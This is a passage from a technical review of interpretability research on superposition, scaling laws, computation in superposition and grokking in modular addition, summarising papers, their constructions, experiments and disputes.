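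A later paper by the same three authors and Sara Kangaslahti, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu et al., 2026), gives a better answer. It fitted separate terms for width, depth and amount of data to about 200 losses from the Chinchilla models. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. So the width exponent stays near 1 when depth has its own term.

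An exponent of 1 could still have a cause other than superposition. Some theories obtain the same exponent by averaging independent errors across many parameters, although Liu and colleagues think these apply mainly to models with more capacity than their data require. Changing the overlaps at a fixed width would give stronger evidence that superposition is the cause. In the autoencoder, changing the weight decay altered the overlaps in this way, and the networks with more superposition had lower losses. The closest example that Liu and colleagues give for language models is nGPT, an architecture that keeps activations and the rows of weight matrices at length one and trains faster. They interpret the faster training as a benefit of superposition, but they did not test this.

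### The autoencoder without forced superposition

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to choose the regime, so their experiments did not show which regime the autoencoder would reach without it. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, removed this control and trained networks with 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and gave the others vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were interchangeable. The share of represented features rose smoothly with width until it reached 100%.

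The explanation compares the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of storing it. Dropping it costs the same at any width. Storing it exposes it to interference, whose variance is proportional to the number of active features E divided by m. The bias must be large enough to silence thousands of inactive features, which adds a logarithm. The two costs are comparable at a critical width of about

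m* ~ E log(n/E),

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, the expression gives about 265. Well above the critical width, the loss per feature is approximately

L ≈ 2σ²E² log(n/E) / (mn),

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's strength. This recovers the 1/m law. Well below the critical width, the loss is almost independent of m. The derivation treats the interference as random noise with a normal distribution, and it matched the trained networks well. The small regular shapes that Elhage and colleagues found play no part in it.

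Even the narrow networks represented more than m features. Guo and colleagues show that storing exactly m rare, independent features is never optimal, because representing another feature in the direction opposite an existing one lowers the loss, as in the two-feature autoencoder. Networks therefore appear to store just the top m features only under strong weight decay. The loss in the wide networks grew roughly as E², whereas Liu and colleagues had found it roughly proportional to E in networks with very unequal feature frequencies and at most about seven active features.

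Guo and colleagues cite one related result from language models. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one and found that the loss reached a floor when the width was below a critical value of the same form.

### Training time and the claim of universal exponents

Superposition can also change how the loss falls during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed importance i^(−b), where feature i has frequency i^(−a). Without superposition, the network learns each feature separately at a rate proportional to its frequency. By time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features, and adding up the errors on the rest gives a loss that falls as

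t^(−(a+2b−1)/a).

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09. When the researchers compressed the features into fewer dimensions with a fixed random matrix and added a ReLU, the exponent in the middle of training was about 1 for every a and b they tried. They observed this value but could not derive it.

Language models improve much more slowly with training than the network studied by Chen and colleagues. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this without superposition. A softmax needs large scores to assign nearly all the probability to one token. Let β be the overall scale of those scores. Over a wide range, the loss is approximately proportional to 1/β, so its gradient is proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent then gives dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², where t is training time, so β grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).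 Pythia models follow this law fairly closely, with fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 in four of them. Chen and colleagues found an exponent of 1 in a network with squared error and no softmax, so their result does not carry over to language models.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the results for time, width and depth into one formula:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

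where τ is the training time weighted by the learning rate and ℓ is the number of layers. The depth term rests on the finding that most middle layers of a language model make small, similar and nearly uncorrelated changes to the activation. Averaging ℓ independent errors reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this leaves open why the layers behave so similarly.

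Liu and Gore hypothesize that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures, while the coefficients depend on the details. If so, interpretability researchers could learn little about a model's features from an exponent, because it would hardly depend on them. The coefficient c_m, however, should depend on how frequent the features are. Guo and colleagues suggest that one might estimate the number of features in natural language from measured losses, though nobody has yet done so.

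The formula also predicts the best shape for a model. The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ, so making a model 1% wider at a fixed size requires removing about 2% of its layers. At the optimum, these two changes have equal and opposite effects on the loss, so c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, and the ratio of width to depth is the same for models of every size. The Chinchilla fit gives a ratio of about 64, but any value from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

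In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found a different pattern. If the ratio of depth to width were constant, the best depth would grow as the cube root of the number of parameters (an exponent of 0.33), but their fitted exponent was 0.46. The best models therefore became deeper relative to their width as they grew. This disagreement is not decisive, because these models are very small and the formula should hold only for large ones.

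The main alternative is that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, as they do when the autoencoder stores only its top m features. Liu and Gore cite one such prediction, based on the statistics of language, that the exponent for the amount of data should be 0.14 to 0.19. This agrees with early training, but the exponent is closer to one third later in training. They suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage. The evidence for universality comes largely from the Chinchilla data, because the Pythia models cover too few sizes to test the width and depth terms well. Gore is also a coauthor of every paper described here that argues for the fixed exponents.

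## Computing more functions than a layer has neurons

The autoencoder only has to return the features it receives, but a layer in a language model also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions food". An AND like this is nonlinear, and an MLP layer gets its nonlinearity from its neurons. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions might therefore still need at least one neuron for each function it computes. Researchers use the term "computation in superposition" for a layer that shares neurons among functions and so computes more functions than it has neurons.

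### A network that computes absolute values

In the first small example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which are sparse numbers between −1 and 1. Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

They then gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none shared a neuron. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. When features were dense, every neuron served a single feature. Slightly polysemantic neurons appeared once each feature was active on about 10% of inputs, and at 0.1% every neuron served many features. Between those two levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations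 would think it had one meaning.

In one network, two features shared a neuron in a way that concentrated the interference in one output, where another neuron cancelled it. In a simplified version, the shared neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then multiplies its activation by ½ for the first output and by 2 for the second. If x₂ = −1, the activation is ½, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives an error of only ¼. If x₁ = 1, the activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1 but the second receives an error of 4. The other neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

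### A construction for all pairwise ANDs

The absolute-value network shows that computations can share neurons, but not to what extent. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of computing the AND of every pair of n on-off features, of which at most s are active at once. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 inputs this takes 499,500 neurons.

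Their construction with m neurons has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1. Each possible connection exists with probability log²n/√m.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the neurons that connect to both.

If both inputs are active, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. If only one is active, each neuron outputs 0 unless another active input also connects to it, which is unlikely when few inputs are active. With 10,000 neurons and a 5% probability for each connection, two inputs share about 25 neurons. If one of the two is active together with one unrelated input, the unrelated input activates about 5% of those 25 neurons, and the readout is about 0.05 instead of 0.

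That figure is an average, but the theorem bounds the error for every pair and every allowed input at once. For a fixed s, a width proportional to log⁸n/ε² keeps all errors below ε. This width grows more slowly than any positive power of n, while the number of ANDs grows as n².

The formula is not very informative about networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, log₂⁸n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Allowing errors of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to 2.5 trillion neurons, whereas one neuron per pair would need only half a trillion. With natural logarithms the figure would be 19 times smaller, and the theorem specifies neither the base of the logarithm nor the constant factor.

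These bounds assume that each input feature arrives separately. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, reading them adds noise, and the theorem requires a width of about √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Errors also build up over several layers, so Hänni and colleagues add a correction layer after each computing layer to push nearly correct values back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width m can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on nearly all allowed inputs.

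### A lower bound, and what it counts

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how narrow such a network can be. Their proof is based on counting the tasks that a single architecture must be able to perform when only its parameters change. Different tasks need different parameters, because the same parameters always give the same outputs, so choosing among T tasks takes at least log₂T bits. For example, there are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 inputs, so a network that can learn any of them needs at least about 8,530 bits of parameters.

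For ordered lists of N pairwise ANDs, the bound is proportional to N log N bits. It still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. If the network consists of a fixed number of m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, then m² must be at least proportional to N log N, so the network can compute at most about m²/log m features. A layer can store many more sparse features than this, because the number that fit can grow exponentially with its width.

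| Task | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Store n sparse features | log n |
| All pairwise ANDs of n separate inputs | log⁸n/ε² |
| All pairwise ANDs of n inputs in superposition | √n/ε², times logarithms |
| Any ordered list of N ANDs, lower bound | √(N log N) |
| Any ordered list of N ANDs, construction | √N log N |

The third row covers about n²/2 ANDs with a width near √n, although the lower bound would require a width of at least n. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the parameters do not have to specify which ANDs to compute. The lower bound applies to architectures that can learn any list of ANDs, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons. A trained language model computes one particular function, so the bound does not directly limit how many features it can compute.

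Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to their bound. When each input takes part in few ANDs, they assign a random set of neurons to each output and send both of that output's inputs to those neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set to each input. Adler and Shavit's newer construction makes no errors, but it assumes that at most two inputs are active, and the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found that small networks trained by gradient descent also route inputs by output.

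### What training finds on the AND task

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. The networks learned a dense solution instead of the sparse construction. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every input, and each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

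For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05, assuming no other inputs are active. The readout adds the first and last groups, subtracts the middle two and multiplies the result by four.

| Active inputs | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.1 | −0.25, −0.25 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
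| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other active inputs add noise, which shrinks when the readout averages over many neurons. The dense network uses all its neurons for every AND, while the sparse construction uses only those connected to both inputs. Newgas estimates that the dense network therefore has a lower error when few inputs are active. At this size, the sparse construction is also hardly sparse. Its formula gives a connection probability of 0.67 with natural logarithms, and with base 2 it gives 1.4, which is not a valid probability.

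The networks still learned the dense solution even when they had enough neurons to use one for each pair. With ten or more active inputs, they began to learn cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Three papers on another small network, all coauthored by Stefan Heimersheim, show how easily a low loss can mislead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained the network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components. It had 50 neurons and 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and the target for each input xᵢ was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix W_E mapped the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose read out the result.

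The baseline network computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the others. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the baseline's loss per feature is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better and seemed to compute all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" to distinguish it from computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the residual stream. The stream was supposed to carry each xᵢ unchanged to the output. But 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each output also received a little of every other input. To reach the target, the neurons had to produce

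ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

The task therefore contained an unintended linear mixing term, M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with M might have learned a better solution that it could keep without M, but when such a network was trained further on clean targets, it immediately returned to the baseline loss. With random versions of M, the advantage over the baseline grew as the entries were scaled up, until they reached a size of about 0.03. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M had its largest eigenvalues.

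This is strong evidence about where the advantage came from, but it does not fully explain the network. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs.

### A different loss gives a shared code

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was ReLU(x). With squared error, the network learned 50 features and ignored the other 50. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the errors across features, divided by their mean, fell from 0.999 to 0.031. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 had a similar effect.

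A short calculation shows why the exponent matters. If a single input is active with strength x > 0, all hidden activations are proportional to x, and the outputs are x times one column of a fixed 100 × 100 matrix P. Perfect outputs would require P to be the identity matrix, but P has rank at most 50 because there are only 50 neurons. As in the linear autoencoder, sharing therefore cannot beat the baseline on squared error. The baseline has an error of 1 on each of the 50 ignored features, or 50 in total. A network that output every feature at half strength and spread small errors evenly over the wrong outputs would also have a total squared error of 50, but its fourth-power errors would total only about 6, versus 50 for the baseline. This limit on squared error does not apply to the absolute-value network, because its outputs pass through another ReLU.

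The trained network's input weights formed two clear groups, around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature had large weights to a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix was almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix (the closest thing to an inverse for a non-square matrix), with a cosine similarity of 0.996.

To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. The second feature became the strongest output for every pair with codewords of equal length. This confirms that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, though it tests only the output weights. In a harder test, they rebuilt the network, keeping the codewords but replacing all the weights with a formula that has three adjustable numbers: the large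 input weight, the small input weight and the scale of the output matrix.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords with little overlap, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features ignored, with a constant offset | 26 |
| Half the features ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

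The choice of codewords hardly matters as long as they overlap little. The remaining 13% comes from variation in the individual weights and from small differences in the output matrix, which the researchers only partly understand. The network also outputs only about 81% of the correct value, which reduces interference with inactive features.

The code resembles the sparse random connections of Hänni and colleagues, although the task is different and the network has no correction layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks. Under the best linear readout, the average squared interference was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum with the fourth-power loss and 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so the fourth-power result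 means that all features remained readable, not that training found an especially good arrangement.

Language models use neither of these losses. *neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) studies a network that is closer to a language model in this respect, because it outputs probabilities through a softmax. The network was trained to spread probability evenly over a few given tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its residual stream. Each token again received a sparse binary code. The hidden layer marks every position used by any of the given tokens, and a token gets a high probability if all its positions are marked. Occasionally the marked positions also cover another token's code, and the network includes that token by mistake. Gibson explains only part of the mechanism and writes that there is no evidence that language models use it.

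### Looking for it in language models

The simplest test, fitting a linear probe for the AND of two features in a language model's activations, would show very little even if the probe succeeded, because a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable, as Hänni and colleagues prove. The readout, which resembles the one in Newgas's networks, adds the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs.

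Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and no other input is active. If both inputs are active, neurons in the first group have an average activation of 0.80 and those in the second group 0.33. If only one input is active, the averages are equal, so their difference is zero. The layer is untrained, and no later layer uses the AND. The result may explain why Sam Marks could read the XOR (one or the other but not both) of arbitrary concepts from language models. Showing that a model uses such a function would require a causal intervention.

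Another approach tests the prediction that computing in superposition requires error correction. A model that corrects errors should suppress small random disturbances but still respond to changes along its feature directions. Earlier experiments found that small changes to an activation often have almost no effect on later layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether this tolerance depends on direction as the theory predicts.

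They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the change near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Then they did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let a and b be the components of a mixture at the threshold, each divided by the amount needed for that direction alone. The researchers fitted the curve

|a|^q + |b|^q = 1.

If q = 2, the curve is a circle, and the model responds to mixtures as it does to the pure directions. If q is larger, the model tolerates larger changes along mixtures, so the pure directions are special. A response with q = 2 cannot single out more directions than the layer has dimensions, so error correction for features in superposition requires a larger q.

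The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B. Some directions came from differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

| Directions | Mean q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
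| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other models and in other layers. As the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones, q fell steadily to about 2.

At q = 2.3, the model tolerates a change only about 5% larger along an equal mixture of two directions than along either direction alone. If each direction had its own independent threshold, the change could be 41% larger. The candidate directions are probably imperfect, though, which would lower q. In a small denoising network with known features, q was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

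Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the model might instead have learned a general robustness to small changes, or might push unusual activations back towards the region where normal ones lie. The experiment also does not count how many functions any layer computes, so it tests one consequence of computation in superposition rather than the sharing of neurons itself. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with the highest possible q and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

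## Modular addition and delayed generalization

Researchers have reverse-engineered networks that do modular addition more completely than almost any other trained networks. The task is to output a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock face p is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. For p = 113 there are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. Researchers train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it has to learn from the examples that 5 comes after 4.

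### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved little for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after about a million, or roughly 110,000 passes over the training data. They called this delayed generalization "grokking". According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team found it after accidentally training a small network for far too long.

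The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, and Power and colleagues left it out of the division run to show how late generalization can begin. The network never generalized on some tables, including x³ + xy² + y mod 97, where even 95% of the entries was not enough.

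### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The algorithm uses a few frequencies k, which are whole numbers from 1 to 56, and has four steps:

1. Represent a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, and b in the same way. These are Fourier features.
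2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each candidate answer c, compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Another identity makes this a weighted sum of the two values from step 2, so a matrix can do it.
4. Add up the results for all the frequencies in use.

The score of candidate c is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

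Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. Sums that wrap around need no special treatment because adding p to an angle's numerator rotates the angle by k full turns.

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but by a small margin. For k = 1 and p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and a neighbouring answer scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, a difference of 0.0015. Any other single frequency gives the same margin but changes which wrong answers rank second. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong one scores −1/2. For a wrong answer, the cosines for all 113 values of k sum to zero because they come from evenly spaced points on a circle. Leaving out k = 0, which contributes 1, gives −1. Frequencies k and 113 − k contribute equally, so the 56 frequencies, one from each pair, sum to −1/2. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14,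 35, 41, 42 and 52.

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| The trained network's five, equally weighted | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 |

The margin matters because a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To make the right answer ten times as likely as the runner-up, a network with one frequency has to multiply its scores by about 1,500, while a network with the five frequencies can leave them almost unchanged. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay penalizes. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that a network with two neurons and sine activations can get every sum right. Two such neurons can supply the sine and cosine of one frequency, so a network can be perfectly accurate and still have a tiny margin.

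### How Nanda and colleagues checked it

The transformer had a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay and generalized after about 10,000 passes over the data. The embeddings had large components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them.

The strongest observational evidence comes from the matrix that turns neuron activations into scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55%. The cosine or sine of the angle for a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. A weighted sum of the five cosines in the formula explains 95% of the variance in the final scores.

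Interventions support the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give 4.73, so the remaining activity produced worse predictions than uniform guessing.

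### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network used, so they could measure how much of the algorithm was present at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is calculated with only those frequencies kept in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it stays low as long as the network relies on memorization, which is spread over many frequencies.

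| Phase | Passes over the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm forms gradually before test accuracy improves, and accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorized solution that was masking the algorithm's effect. Both progress measures require knowing which frequencies the network uses at the end of training, so they can explain a jump afterwards but could not have predicted when it would happen. Barez and colleagues call grokking the setting where progress measures have been demonstrated most completely.

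Varma and colleagues argue that the general algorithm replaces memorization because it is more efficient. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while the general algorithm needs about the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, the general algorithm produces the same scores with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. From this explanation they predicted, and then confirmed, the surprising result that a network that has already grokked can go back to memorizing if its training continues on a small enough dataset.

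Training loss does not have to be near zero during the delay. In 20 runs in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), training loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features were useful before the network had learned to use them well. Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which helps the weights keep changing when the loss is flat.

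The delay also occurs in tasks without trigonometry and in models other than neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports producing it on images, language and molecules and eliminating it on algorithmic tasks. The paper proposes that training loss is low for a wide range of weight sizes but test loss is low only for a narrow one, so a network that starts with weights that are too large fits the training data first and generalizes only after its weights have shrunk. A delay is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a network has learned.

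### Explicit weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer and squaring as its activation function. Each neuron has one frequency k. It adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b and squares the sum. Writing A and B for the two angles, each with its own constant offset (phase),

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

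Only the term cos(A + B) is useful. The output weights multiply the whole expression by another cosine, whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. The phases then cancel in the useful term, so its contributions from all neurons reinforce the correct answer. The other terms keep random phases and largely cancel when summed over many neurons, so accuracy improves with width.

Gromov's trained networks learned nearly the same solution. Their phases approximately satisfied the required relation and cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases would. The networks grokked under plain gradient descent with squared error and no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not grok without some form of regularization. Evidently, weight decay is not the only way to get from memorization to the algorithm.

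The construction also covers sums of arbitrary functions of the two numbers, such as n² + m². Gromov had no formula for multiplication, though the networks could learn it. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

### The largest margin

Gromov's construction does not explain why training should lead to these weights. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They looked for the network with the largest margin over all pairs for a given size of weights. The weights that minimize the regularized loss approach this solution as weight decay becomes very weak.

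Their proof starts with a single neuron. Its average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes at that frequency, one for each input and one for the output. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, every amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2, so each product is about 35% of what a single frequency would give, and the two together reach about 71%. The best neuron therefore uses only one frequency. The network must still use all of them, because at the optimum the gap between the correct answer's score and each wrong answer's score has to be the same, as in the last row of the table of margins.

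The theorem assumes that the network trains on the full table, uses squaring as its activation, and has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. It also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' norms. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with this measure as the penalty, every neuron had a single frequency and every frequency appeared. A ReLU network with ordinary weight decay came close, with about 90% of each neuron's input weights at one frequency.

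The transformer uses only five of the 56 frequencies, contrary to the prediction that all of them appear. A lack of neurons does not explain this, since the prediction requires 4 × 112 = 448 and the transformer has 512. The weight penalty may be a better explanation. Doubling the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies both its output and the cubic penalty by eight, so the penalty for a given total output is the same with one large neuron as with several small ones. Ordinary weight decay rises only fourfold, so it favours a few large neurons. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, doubling the weights multiplies both the output and ordinary weight decay by four, and such networks can end up using every frequency. A transformer multiplies more matrices in sequence, so weight decay should again favour a few large neurons. But the transformer also has attention and is trained on only part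 of the table, so this explanation is plausible but has not been derived.

### Why gradient descent finds waves

Under certain conditions, training ends at the solution with the largest margin. Two papers from 2026 study how training gets there. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23 and found all 11 frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, which cancels the unwanted terms more reliably than random phases would.

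Their theory describes a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. If u, v and w are the amplitudes of one frequency in the two inputs and the output, and their phases are already aligned, the equations for small weights are

du/dt = Cvw − λu,

and the same with the letters exchanged, where λ is the strength of weight decay and C a constant. If the three amplitudes are equal, this becomes da/dt = Ca² − λa. A frequency grows only if its amplitude starts above λ/C, and otherwise it decays to zero.

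Growth is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so it is even more uneven than in the two-layer linear network, where a small mode grows in proportion to its size. Without weight decay, the amplitude at time t is a₀/(1 − Ca₀t). If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, the smaller one has grown only elevenfold by the time the formula for the larger one reaches infinity. The formula stops being valid before then because the weights are no longer small, but by that point the larger frequency is clearly ahead. The random starting values therefore determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. When the network sees only part of the table, He and colleagues find that it first memorizes the training pairs through a noisy version of this competition. Weight decay then removes the unneeded frequencies, and test accuracy rises.

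This analysis describes the weights in terms of waves from the start. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that it should explain why waves are the right description instead of assuming it. They trace the waves to the training data. For a given a, the answer is b shifted by a, and the matrices that perform these shifts are the main way the training data enter the equations for small weights. The eigenvectors of these matrices are waves, as they were for the months, so different frequencies evolve separately at first.

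The derivation requires small initial weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero. To see how weight decay selects among neurons, Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table and gave a tenth of those pairs random labels:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Learned | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Learned | Nearly all correct |
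| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalizes well |
| 0.001 | Training fails to converge | | |

With weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. The random labels contributed almost nothing to their growth.

### The clock and the pizza

All these accounts involve waves, but a network can combine waves in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers for p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave equal weight to every position. Both placed the numbers on circles and solved the task perfectly.

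The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. It has to multiply functions of a by functions of b, and attention can do this because its weights depend on the input. The network with constant attention instead averaged the two points on the circle. The average lies in the direction of the angle halfway between them, or directly opposite. Doubling that angle gives the angle for a + b. The network can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and two ReLUs make an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because it uses the inside of the circle, which they divide into slices. Its score for candidate c is

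|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the length of the average, and it vanishes when the two points are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. For p = 59 and k = 1, the factor is only 0.027 for two numbers 29 apart. At k = 2 it is 0.999 for the same pair, so another frequency can compensate.

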